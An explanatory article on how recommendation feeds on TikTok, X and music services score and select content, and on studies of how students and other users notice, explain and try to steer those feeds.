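# How students notice, steer and learn from AI recommendation feeds

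## How a recommendation feed learns from its user

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and selects or orders content accordingly. The stream of posts, videos or songs it selects for a user is called a feed. TikTok, the short-video service, opens on a feed called the For You page, which chooses videos based on predictions about the user rather than the accounts the user follows. X (formerly Twitter) has a For You timeline that works similarly, and music services use related methods to choose the next song. Through these feeds, students routinely encounter machine learning, in which programs find patterns in records of past behaviour and apply them to new cases. Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues (2024), who taught 209 Finnish pupils aged 11 to 15 how social media works, write in *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children's Understanding*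 that most young people use these services actively, but often without knowing what data the platforms collect or how they use it.

When someone opens the app, the system gathers a pool of candidate items, predicts how this user would respond to each one, combines the predictions into one score per item, and shows the items in roughly the order of their scores. It uses whatever the user does next, including scrolling past without touching anything, as data for later recommendations.

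### What the system records

An explicit signal is an action that states a preference, such as a like, a follow or a press on "Not Interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching to the end or skipping. Dwell time, the time a user stays on one item, is also an implicit signal. Engagement means all the measurable responses that a platform predicts and usually tries to increase.

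Vartiainen and colleagues sort the same material by how the platform gets it. Users enter some of it when they sign up (name, age, location). The platform records some from their behaviour, including clicks, time spent on an item and even typing speed. It infers the rest by comparing a user with similar users, and these inferences can include film tastes or political leanings that the user never mentioned.

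According to TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, the system uses the videos a user has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts the user follows, and the device's language, region and operating system. It also uses facts about each video, including its length, soundtrack, hashtags and time of posting. *TikTok tells us more about "the algorithm"* (Tech Brew, 2020) reports that when the company first described its system, in June 2020, the strong signals were sharing a video, following its creator and watching the whole video, which doesn't require pressing a button.

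That makes TikTok different from a service on which newcomers begin by choosing friends. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, point out that TikTok starts inferring interests from watching behaviour at once, and that it has a reputation for doing so quickly. TikTok (2023) says that a new feed starts from interests the user states, but users can skip that question, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they set up artificial accounts to test the app. The difference matters most when a user has had enough of a subject. They can unfollow whoever posts about it on a feed built from follows, but it is much less obvious what to do on a feed built from watch time.

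### Gathering the candidates

No system can run its best model over every post each time somebody opens an app, so a step that needs less computation first narrows the pool. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that this step gathers about 1,700 posts in an older version of X's code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 are kept because safety checks remove some posts after the ranking.

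X (2026) draws its candidates mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search through everybody else's posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from a blocked author or contain a muted word.

To choose among strangers' posts, a feed has to predict which ones might suit the user. The classic method is collaborative filtering, which assumes that the more two people's interests have matched so far, the more likely they are to match on something new. In TikTok's example, if another user has engaged with two videos that you also engaged with, the system may predict that you will engage with a third video from that person's history. This prediction doesn't require any information about what the videos contain.

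In X's version, one part of the model learns to turn a user's characteristics and history into a long list of numbers, and a second part learns to do the same for every post. The system retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's, as measured by a dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Recent behaviour changes the user's list, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the model also keeps a more lasting representation of each user, so a new interest does not simply wipe out the old ones.

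A student's feed depends partly on what strangers with similar habits did, and the student's own reactions affect what those strangers see. This is easy to miss from inside a single account. X's developers explain in their code comments that a complaint about a post mostly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who complained.

### From predictions to one score

For each candidate, the model estimates the probability of several different responses. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, finishing, skipping, visiting the author's profile and tapping the soundtrack. X's published description names fifteen responses, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

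Score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the response)

X publishes the formula in this form. TikTok describes the step only in words, as combining the predictions for each interaction into an overall score.

Suppose a video feed predicts only two responses, liking a video and finishing it, and gives them weights of 1 and 2.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of finishing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
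| Video A | 10% | 60% | 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.30 |
| Video B | 20% | 30% | 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 |
| Video A, after repeated skips | 10% | 30% | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 |

At first A ranks above B, although the user is twice as likely to like B. Then the user skips several videos that resemble A. The model lowers its estimate of the chance that this user would finish A from 60% to 30%, which drops A's score to 0.70 and moves B into first place. The ranking changes even though the user has stated no preference and nothing about B has changed.

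The order can also flip without any change in the user. If the platform counted finishing as only 0.2, A would score 0.22 and B 0.26. In this example A leads only while finishing is worth more than a third of a like, and nobody can work out that threshold by studying the user. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish forecasting how people will react from setting how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment the platform makes.

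X has made some of its judgments public. These are weights from the August 2026 code, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them, with the figure for dwell time from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
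| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary sharing | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second of dwell time | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Within a day, people were dividing 234 by 0.5 and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. The weight on reports multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a very large weight they would hardly affect the score. With the weights in the table, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer presses "Not interested" subtracts almost as much, 0.043.

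The dwell-time figure is small, but it applies to every predicted second, so thirty seconds add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against reading such sums as an exchange rate between behaviours, because the effect in practice depends on how the predictions are distributed.

Any such table also goes out of date quickly. After Twitter first released its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that platforms often adjust their weights, and that the published file had already changed once. A reply had a weight of 13.5 then, compared with 5 in August 2026. By early December, according to one user's reading of the latest code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "Not interested" had moved to −55.72. The "Not interested" penalty was larger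 in absolute terms but slightly smaller relative to a like, at about 79 to 1 instead of 86 to 1, and relative sizes decide the order in a weighted sum.

Adding up the predictions is a design choice that lets a high value for one response make up for a low value for another. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources on X. Likes and reposts take one click, while replies and quotes take some thought. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites, against 46.4% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. When Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure, or widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow it. This result comes from a simulation, and replies and quotes may not be as thoughtful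 as the argument assumes, since a furious reply also takes effort to write.

### Known interests and new ones

If a feed showed only the items it scored highest, it would keep showing the kinds of items that had worked before. It would also stop learning about other items, because it gets no reaction to items it never shows. Engineers call this the trade-off between exploitation (showing items the system already predicts will do well) and exploration (giving some places in the feed to items the user may or may not like).

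TikTok checks whether consecutive videos are too alike, for example because they share a sound, and replaces some of them. After X adds up each post's score, it lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, but never under 25%. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. A further step accepts some lower-scoring posts near the top to add variety.

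Those measures make the feed more varied, but they are not quite exploration, because the system may already have confident predictions about every item involved. X's code has a separate mechanism for exploration. In the August version, it could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The system mainly learns from this how people receive a new post, and any widening of the viewer's interests is a by-product.

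Some evidence suggests that users like variety in their feeds. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had 68 TikTok users, recruited on a university campus and online, browse their own For You pages in ten-minute sessions. They also analysed donated viewing histories covering more than 2.65 million videos. They found that participants liked changes of topic and that people's interests shifted often.

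### When a reaction becomes data

The last step of the loop takes longer than many users expect. Masood and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations did not reflect actions the user had just taken. They measured this from outside the system and do not claim to know the cause. X's code contains one mechanism that would cause a delay on X. After building a feed, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a refresh within that time can reuse them without making new predictions. A student who likes a post, refreshes and sees much the same feed therefore learns very little about whether the like counted.

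### Music, video and social feeds

The loop is the same for all three kinds of feed, but the evidence it uses differs, in large part because people use each medium differently.

Full-screen video produces the densest record of user behavior. Only one video is shown at a time, so all viewing time can be attributed to that video, and the user has to swipe to leave it. A few minutes of watching can produce dozens of finishes and skips without the user deliberately stating a preference. Finishes are harder to interpret when videos vary in length, since almost anyone will finish an eight-second clip, and TikTok takes a video's length into account.

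A social feed often shows more than one post on the screen, so it is harder to tell which one held the user's attention. A wider range of explicit actions helps make up for this. The feed can also use relationships between users, whereas a music service has no close equivalent to a conversation between friends. For example, X's code raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when the two people follow each other and the post is an original one.

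Vartiainen and colleagues also included music listening among the everyday traces in a game where pupils built a profile of a mystery user. A music app can record plays, skips, searches, saved songs and additions to playlists. Finishing a song is weaker evidence of interest than finishing a video, because a song can play to the end with nobody in the room. A skip is stronger evidence because someone has to reach for the phone. Repetition also means something different in music, since people play a favourite song many times, whereas X filters out posts that the user has already seen. The same listener may want quiet instrumentals for revision and something else on the bus, and a record of plays will mix these preferences together unless the system also takes account of the time or the setting.

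### What remains secret

European law requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, but it does not mention source code. TikTok describes its system only in plain language. The company says its list of signals is not exhaustive and gives no weights, so readers can tell that finishing a video and liking it both count, but not which counts more.

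X has gone much further in publishing its code. Bekavac and Mayer, at the University of St. Gallen, examined the version updated in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it. Thirteen times they could go no further because the release left out a model, service, list of labels or setting that the running system needs. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

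Their count does not apply to the later code. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that on 13 August 2026 X published what it called "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline". The release included the working weights, the visibility filters and the code for training the ranking model, with synthetic data for outsiders to experiment on. But some settings depend on which experimental group a user falls into, and Mick could not confirm whether a new rule against posts that fish for replies was live, because one switch was missing from the public code. Bekavac and Mayer observe that outsiders cannot verify that a company runs the code it discloses.

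Further publication would also not easily show why the system predicts that a particular user will reply to a particular post. X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and that a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now determines what is relevant from each user's history. The weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but the prediction itself depends on patterns the model learned in training, which nobody can read from the code.

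### Why the same act can mean different things

Even if all of it were public, the system would still be working from behaviour. Trattner (2026), who researches news recommender systems, illustrates the problem with this in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading and watching everything about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Watch time alone cannot reliably show whether a viewer finished a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it was true.

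In the invented example above, video A had a 60% chance of being finished, which added 1.20 to its score whatever the reason for finishing. TikTok's own description likewise defines a prediction as the likelihood that a user will interact with a video, then treats a higher combined score as a closer match to the user's preferences. The assumption that interaction reflects preference will often be right, but it fails when people attend closely to things they would rather not see. Li and Gao cite an audit by Milli and colleagues (2025), which found that X's timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want.

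Other signals help to some extent. A viewer who presses "Not interested" after finishing a frightening video gives the system information it could not get from watch time. Some platforms now also accept typed instructions, although Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, combines these with the signals it already has. Skips are also ambiguous, because the viewer may have found the video dull, seen it already or been interrupted.

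## How users notice that a feed is selected for them

A recommender system selects posts before the feed appears, and nothing on the screen shows that it left others out. Users learn about the selection by working it out or hearing about it from someone. Algorithmic awareness is researchers' term for knowing that software selects the feed and that one's own behaviour affects the selection.

Users can know some things about how a feed is selected without knowing others. They may know that the feed is drawn from a larger pool, that what they like, search for and watch changes the selection, or something about how it changes, for example that watching a video to the end counts in favour of similar videos. They often don't learn these things in that order. *Making Sense of Algorithm* (Felaco, 2025), a study of 50 young TikTok users in Italy, similarly distinguishes perceiving algorithms from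 understanding how they operate.

### Facebook's missing posts

In the best-known early study, *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users aged 18 to 64 in and around Champaign, Illinois. Five were students. According to Social Science Space, the study ran from April to November 2013, when Facebook's main feed, the News Feed, already showed only some of what a user's friends posted.

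The researchers first tested awareness of the algorithm indirectly, by asking each of the 40 participants whether a public story shared by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) said it definitely would. They thought that if they missed a friend's post, they must have scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed.

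Participants then used FeedVis, a tool the researchers had built. One column listed everything their friends had posted over up to a week, and a second listed only the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Another view sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. Many people who hadn't known about the filtering were shocked at how much longer the first column was. Seven had assumed that certain friends did not post. One participant had judged a friendship by the feed: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person".

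Some participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filtering once they saw what it removed. Much of that was friends' chatter with people the participants didn't know. On average, participants wanted to move 43% of their friends to a different category, but only 17% of the posts. Two to six months later, 30 of them answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and 21 said they had started trying to influence what it showed them. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

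Eslami and colleagues recruited participants to match the US population on gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, but 40 people from one area are too few to show what share of Americans knew about the filtering. The differences between those who knew and those who didn't are more informative. The 15 who knew opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest, although a few very heavy users probably pulled the higher average up. All 15 posted at least occasionally and had used at least one setting to adjust their feed. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they could see how many people each post had reached. Years on Facebook and number of friends made no noticeable difference.

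The researchers conclude from this that people do not learn about an algorithm just by seeing its output, and that without outside information they have to engage with it actively. That may well be right, but the comparison can't establish whether the awareness or the engagement came first. Someone who already suspects that Facebook hides posts has more reason to look through the settings.

### What prompts people to notice

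Twelve of the 15 had noticed that some friends appeared in the feed far more often than others. One had over 900 friends and felt that only about 30 of them ever appeared. A few had visited a friend's page and found posts that had never appeared in their feed. Seven had reasoned that something had to be filtering the posts because they had so many friends posting so much. Only three had learned about the filtering from other people or the news.

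On Facebook, a friend's absence from the feed is a good clue that posts are being selected, because users know roughly whose posts to expect. Users of TikTok's For You page can't know which strangers' videos they didn't see, so they have to notice the selection from the videos that do appear.

Repetition is the most obvious clue that a feed is selected for its user. In *Learning in and about a filtered universe*, De Groot, de Haan and van Dijken (2023) interviewed Dutch secondary-school pupils. One said that liking a single video about Israel or Palestine immediately fills the For You page with the subject. Others had noticed similar effects after searching, sharing or looking at something for a long time. Because the change comes straight after something the user did, it also shows users that their own actions influence the selection.

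Users can also notice that a feed is selected for them when the selection fits them badly. De Groot and colleagues recount an example from the media researcher Taina Bucher, in which a Facebook user was surprised by advertisements that implied she was pregnant and single. She was not single. She had apparently assumed that Facebook tracked her and would get such things right, and the mistake made her aware of that assumption.

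The evidence that users notice the selection because matches are uncannily good is weaker. A few of the Dutch pupils felt spied upon and disliked how much information the internet had about them. One was uneasy at how quickly content from people in her own network appeared, as though they were keeping an eye on her. These remarks show that accurate matches can make people uncomfortable, but not that the pupils found out about the selection that way.

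Comparing phones should be the quickest way to discover that feeds differ. Some of the Dutch pupils thought that all users saw the same content, and a few minutes with a classmate's For You page would probably have corrected them. The evidence for this is indirect. FeedVis showed people a comparison they could not easily have made themselves, and it surprised even daily Facebook users.

Cotter and Reisdorf (2020), in *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps*, describe platform algorithms as "experience technologies" because people learn so much about them through use. One drawback is that users tend not to apply what they learn in one context to another. De Groot and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Swart, which found that people who knew their apps tailored advertisements were no more aware that the apps might also tailor the ordinary stories around them.

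### What Dutch pupils knew and did not apply

De Groot and colleagues looked for this problem directly. They interviewed 18 pupils from six pre-vocational schools, thirteen girls and five boys aged 12 to 16, in pairs for about 40 minutes. Each pupil chose a subject people disagree about, such as Covid restrictions, and searched for it on their own phone in an app they often used. The pairs then discussed two short stories about people whose opinions had drifted apart because of what they saw online.

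Every pupil could give an example of filtering. Most explained it as an "if I do X, then Y happens" rule tied to a feature of the app, such as the like, follow or "Not Interested" button. Only a few mentioned other people's behaviour, for instance saying they saw posts that many others had liked. The pupils had therefore learned a lot about their own influence on the feed, but little about how comparisons with other users also shape it.

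They rarely used what they knew when they judged the content itself. Most believed that they saw a variety of opinions. One pupil, who described herself as more pro-Palestine, had seen no TikTok posts from supporters of Israel and explained that this was "because not much happens in Israel". Like the Facebook user who took a friend's missing posts as a sign that they weren't close, she mistook a gap in the feed for a fact about the world. When the researchers turned to the two stories, only one pair recognised that a one-sided selection might affect someone's opinions.

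Most of the pupils liked the filtering because it saved them from having to look things up. They didn't worry about it because they felt they could change the feed by liking things. One boy was more wary and sometimes held back a like so that he would keep seeing different opinions. He also used YouTube in incognito mode to avoid recommendations based on his history.

De Groot and colleagues suggest that platforms may produce this feeling of control by offering buttons that visibly do something while keeping the range of options small, but eighteen interviews can't test that idea. The pupils had mostly learned from feeds that worked smoothly, which complicates Bucher's view that people come to understand algorithms when something goes wrong. The sample is small, comes from one school track and was chosen by teachers and youth workers, so the study cannot show how common such reasoning is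 among Dutch teenagers. But it shows that a pupil can explain how to change a feed and, a few minutes later, mistake that feed for a full picture of a conflict.

### From Norway in 2016 to Britain in 2025

Population surveys cover far more people, but their questions are much simpler. *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms") (Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) reports on surveys of 1,558 people in Norway in autumn 2016 and 1,624 in autumn 2018, weighted to match the population. Respondents said how much they knew about the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content online, with Spotify, YouTube, social media and online newspapers given as examples.

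In 2016, 58.2% said they had no awareness of this. Two years later, 40.6% said so, and the share reporting at least some awareness had risen from 29.0% to 38.6%. Nothing in the survey explains such a large change. Gran and colleagues suggest that publicity around the EU's new data protection rules and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, both in 2018, may have contributed, along with heavier use of the services.

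*To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Grant, 2021) sorts respondents into six types: unaware, uncertain, affirmative, neutral, sceptical and critical. It found that people who reported more awareness of algorithms had more definite opinions about algorithmic recommendations, whether good or bad. Those who reported little awareness were more likely to be neutral or to say they didn't know.

More recent British figures are much higher. *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that in 2024, 85% of internet users aged 16 and over said they knew that apps and sites use algorithms to tailor what people see, up from 81% a year earlier. These figures can't be read as a continuation of the Norwegian trend, because the country and the question are different and Ofcom counted only internet users.

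The charity Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over. Seventy-three per cent knew that they could change their feed by watching or interacting more with certain content, and 77% knew about pressing "not interested" or disliking videos. Yet 40% said they did not understand how social media algorithms work, and only 36% felt in control of what they saw. Taken with Ofcom's figure, this suggests that most people in the UK now know that their feeds are selected for them and that they can influence the selection, but many still feel that they don't understand how it works.

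The recent evidence on children is less precise. MLex's *UK children's use of online platforms outpaces their risk awareness, study finds* (2026), a trade-press report on Ofcom-sponsored research, describes their understanding of algorithms as mixed.

### How researchers measure awareness

Much of the difference between studies comes from how they measure awareness. The simplest method is self-report, in which people rate their own awareness. Gran and colleagues used it, as did *How Algorithmic Awareness Predicts Passive and Active Social Media Content Engagement Behavior* (Pierre and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2025), a survey of 990 adult social media users in the United States. Other studies use knowledge questions to check people's beliefs against how algorithms work. In *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese did this to identify mistaken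 beliefs among a representative sample of 2,106 people in the Netherlands. A third method is to set tasks that require people to use their knowledge, such as the question about Sarah, the Dutch pupils' searches, and the imagined TikTok situations that Felaco put to young Italians.

Self-reports can overstate awareness because people boast. Gran and colleagues acknowledge this and add that answers may reflect self-confidence as much as knowledge. They assume that boasting stays fairly constant over time, which would make the change between 2016 and 2018 more trustworthy than the level reported in either year. But boasting may vary between men and women or between age groups, which would distort the gaps in reported awareness between them.

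People can also say they know something that isn't true. In Cybersmile's survey, 72% said they were aware of clearing the cache as a way to change their algorithm, almost as many as said they knew about watching more of something. Clearing an app's cache deletes temporary files from the phone, but the platform keeps a logged-in user's viewing history on its own servers, so there is little reason to expect the feed to change.

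Ofcom has compared people's confidence with their performance on related skills. In its 2024 survey, 82% of online adults felt confident that they could recognise advertising, but only 51% of search engine users correctly explained why sponsored results appeared at the top of a Google page. Among those aged 16 to 24, 52% were confident but wrong. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 52% of British teenagers felt confident about recognising AI-generated content, but a quarter of those failed to identify the AI-generated image they saw. Neither test was about feeds, but people are unlikely to judge their own ability much more accurately with a system they can't see.

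The Dutch interviews show the same thing about feeds. A survey would have counted all 18 pupils as aware, because they could all have truthfully said they knew that apps select content.

Self-reports can also understate awareness. Gran and colleagues used the word "algorithms" in their question, and they acknowledge that someone may know that a feed responds to them without knowing the word. In a German survey published by reframe[Tech], 75% of people with a lower-level secondary education were familiar with the term "artificial intelligence", but only 54% with "algorithm".

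A combined score can also hide differences between kinds of knowledge. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) measured awareness and knowledge among 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who scored higher worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles, but were less likely to correct misinformation or engage with opposing views. These are correlations, and Chung suggests that people who understand the system may feel they have little power over it. The literature review *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) found that the field lacks a cohesive framework, so percentages from different studies are a poor basis for ranking countries or age groups.

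### Age and education

Within a single survey the comparisons are safer. This is the share of Norwegians who told Gran and colleagues that they had no awareness of algorithms:

| Group | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| School education only | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Shorter higher education | 49.7% | 31.3% |
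| Longer higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |

By 2018 people in their thirties and forties had caught up with the youngest group on this measure, although the youngest were still more likely to claim high or very high awareness (20.1% against 16.9%). People over 50 were still far behind. Eder and Sehl surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the UK about personalised news in January 2021, and also found differences by age, gender and political interest (*Being aware of algorithmic personalization*).

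The gap between the least and most educated people narrowed from 28 percentage points to 22 in Norway but widened in Germany. According to reframe[Tech], the share of people in Germany who knew little or nothing about the term "algorithm" fell from 31% to 17% among the highly educated between 2018 and 2022, but only from 75% to 68% among the least educated. The German question may partly measure vocabulary, which people pick up at school and at work.

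In a recent British survey, Ofcom found that 78% of internet users over 65 had heard of algorithms that tailor content, compared with about 90% of those aged 35 to 44. The oldest group knew the most about how companies collect data about their users. Eight in ten over-65s knew about cookies, compared with 55% of those aged 16 to 24, and 43% knew all four methods in the survey, compared with 19%. These figures somewhat overstate older people's knowledge, since 21% of over-65s have no internet access at home and those who are online may be better informed than the rest. Even so, heavy use of feeds has evidently not taught many young people how companies collect their data.

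In a survey of 7,533 adults, 89% knew that companies collected their data, but only 31% could identify how, according to Price's *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (2026). Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) describes the survey.

This evidence shows little about how school pupils differ from college students. Ofcom's 16-to-24 band and the Norwegian 15-to-29 band both include pupils, college students and people who have left education. Studies of a single group use different methods: paired interviews with the Dutch pupils, a study of 87 Irish teenagers described in the next section, and Project Information Literacy's (2020) focus groups with 103 students from eight US colleges and universities. Comparing their results would confuse differences in age with differences in country, type of school and method. De Groot and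 colleagues think critical reflection on feeds may grow with age, but they caution against assuming that it develops naturally. They also expect awareness to differ between school tracks.

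## How students explain what their feeds do

People who know that software selects what appears in their feed may not know how it chooses. They fill this gap with folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works. Users form these theories through everyday use and act on them, whether they are right or wrong. The Dutch pupils' "if I do X, then Y happens" rules were small folk theories. Larger ones include ideas about what the company wants, what it knows about its users, or whom it treats unfairly.

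People often hold several theories at once about how a feed works. *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, by Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, cites an earlier study that found at least ten theories of how Facebook chose posts. Some were about how often two people interacted, and others were about how many reactions a post had or when it was posted. Siles and colleagues found two main theories about Spotify, the music-streaming service, in Costa Rica, and some listeners moved back and forth between them.

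### Where the explanations come from

People base much of their explanation of a feed on trying things and watching what happens. For *Learning to like TikTok . . . and not*, 43 users kept diaries about the app for a month and then discussed it in focus groups. Their awareness of the algorithm developed over time, so a single interview would show only one point in that process. They adjusted their expectations, tried to "train" the app, felt it becoming personal to them, and noticed the recommendations getting more and less relevant.

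People also draw on other services to explain how a feed works. A 45-year-old doctoral student told Siles and colleagues that Spotify was just like Netflix, because both kept recommending the same things. A musician had formed his idea of Spotify by contrasting it with Apple Music. This is slightly at odds with studies of awareness, which found that users tend not to apply what they learn in one context to another. Perhaps they apply an explanation to another service when the two seem to do the same job.

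Students can draw on their field of study to explain a feed, as when an electrical engineering student called Spotify a "feedback control system". When a participant described Spotify as a social being, another engineering student asked whether the speaker was an arts major. But participants' explanations did not always match their fields, since some engineers personified Spotify and some artists saw it as a machine.

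Some explanations come from hearsay. One young engineer had "heard" that electronic gadgets learn people's tastes by listening to them. Content creators exchange more specialised hearsay, comparing experiences to work out what gets a video shown, which the researcher Sophie Bishop calls algorithmic gossip. Viewers pick some of this up, although advice on reaching an audience doesn't necessarily help someone who wants a better feed. In Penn State News' *Q&A*, the researchers Kelley Cotter and Ankolika De explain that typical users combine their own observations with what they gather from creators and the media. De adds that people speculate because platforms are secretive about their algorithms.

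Users seem to pick up platforms' statements mainly as slogans. Listeners who thought of Spotify as a machine repeated almost word for word the streaming industry's promise of mathematically precise recommendations for each individual.

### Stories that users tell one another

Some TikTok videos open with a line such as "if you see this". Cotter, DeCook and colleagues (2022) note in *In FYP We Trust* that the media researcher Andreas Schellewald documented the format, though its share of TikTok's content is unclear. Schellewald observed the app for six months in 2020 and then interviewed 30 young adults in Britain, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living around London. They hardly ever posted, and they scrolled through the For You page when bored, tired or stressed.

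Schellewald separates stories about algorithms from information about them. People value information because they can check it. A story conveys what it was like to use the thing, and listeners may benefit from it without learning how the algorithm works. Velta, a recent graduate, had seen videos whose creators listed the viewer's supposed traits, such as being single, a student and in London, and credited the algorithm with the match. Every trait fitted her, and she started wondering how the app had got this information about her. A similar video really frightened a politics student for a moment, but neither of them learned more about how the algorithm worked.

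Other stories are about how hard it is to stop. "Rest area" videos show a calm scene and encourage the viewer to pause. Schellewald found these himself, and none of the 30 interviewees had seen one. But one man said that ordinary comments like "it's 3 am, why am I here?" would make him put the videos away.

Schellewald concludes that these stories make people think again about an algorithm they had stopped noticing, but don't make them more knowledgeable. But Iris, one of his interviewees, had used TikTok since early 2019 and became fully aware of its algorithm only when she saw people joking about it. The videos that list a viewer's traits are weak evidence that the feed is accurate, because "Single, student, London" describes many TikTok users in London, and anyone it doesn't describe can swipe past.

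### What 87 Irish students said

*A Seat at The Table* (Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) reports on five focus groups with 87 students aged 15 to 18 (42 girls and 45 boys). All were in Transition Year, an optional year of work experience and projects in the middle of Irish secondary school. Their schools included a girls' school, a boys' school, an Irish-language school and one serving a disadvantaged community.

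Each session lasted about two hours. Students sat with friends at small tables, each with a facilitator and a note-taker, and had about 15 minutes for each of six scenarios:

1. Someone opens an app to check one thing and loses half an hour or more.
2. An app recommends something useful, such as a study tip.
3. The recommendations don't match who the user is, or differ between boys and girls.
4. An upsetting video appears, and the app then shows more like it.
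5. The app shows posts that the user dislikes or disagrees with.
6. The students design a feature to make recommendations more useful, fun or safe.

The researchers began every session with a presentation on recommender systems, so the study can't show what the students would have said unaided. The scenarios also supplied part of the explanation, such as that an app follows one upsetting video with more of them. The researchers worked from sticky notes and note-takers' booklets, and they mostly report what "many" or "several" students thought, without counts. Teachers helped choose the participants, and students with significant mental health needs did not have to take part.

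The explanations were nevertheless detailed. One 16-year-old girl wrote that the algorithm goes by "watch history and your personal subscriptions". Others mentioned how long they watched, what they liked and shared, and whose profiles they visited. Some thought even a like they gave without realising could change what they saw next. Another 16-year-old girl liked videos so that similar ones would appear when she was in the mood for them. She wrote "Manipulate algorithm to show more of them later", which the researchers describe as "training the algorithm". She also listed the information she thought the algorithm had about her, including her nationality, age, sport and friends.

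Many connected this to money, which the Dutch pupils' rules left out. One note read "more time on TikTok = more ads = more revenue". A 17-year-old boy reasoned that watching more gives the company more data, and so more money. Another boy objected that creators and platforms profit from users' attention while "we don't get that money". The presentation could explain some of the difference from the Dutch interviews.

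The students blamed compulsive scrolling partly on the feed and partly on their own habits. One girl said it was muscle memory, with the brain switching off. Another enjoyed personalised content but found that "sometimes it's too good and I end up scrolling for ages". A third girl wrote, "After 10 o'clock the content becomes freaky". The feed may change at night, or tired students may watch things they would skip in the afternoon and then get more of them. Students reported both seeing worse content late at night and being less able to turn away from it.

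When a facilitator asked one table whether the algorithm wanted to manipulate them, three students said yes and a fourth said "kinda". The wording already implied that the algorithm wants things, so their answers are weak evidence that students think of it that way without prompting.

Many students doubted that they had much influence over their feeds. They complained that unwanted videos kept coming back and that reporting a post rarely worked. One boy got so little response from the feedback options that he reset his TikTok. But another boy swiped quickly past upsetting videos on Instagram, and they went away. Nyhan and colleagues take the complaints to show that platforms put watch time ahead of what users explicitly tell them. That may be true, but it needs a test on real feeds, because students can't tell why an unwanted video comes back.

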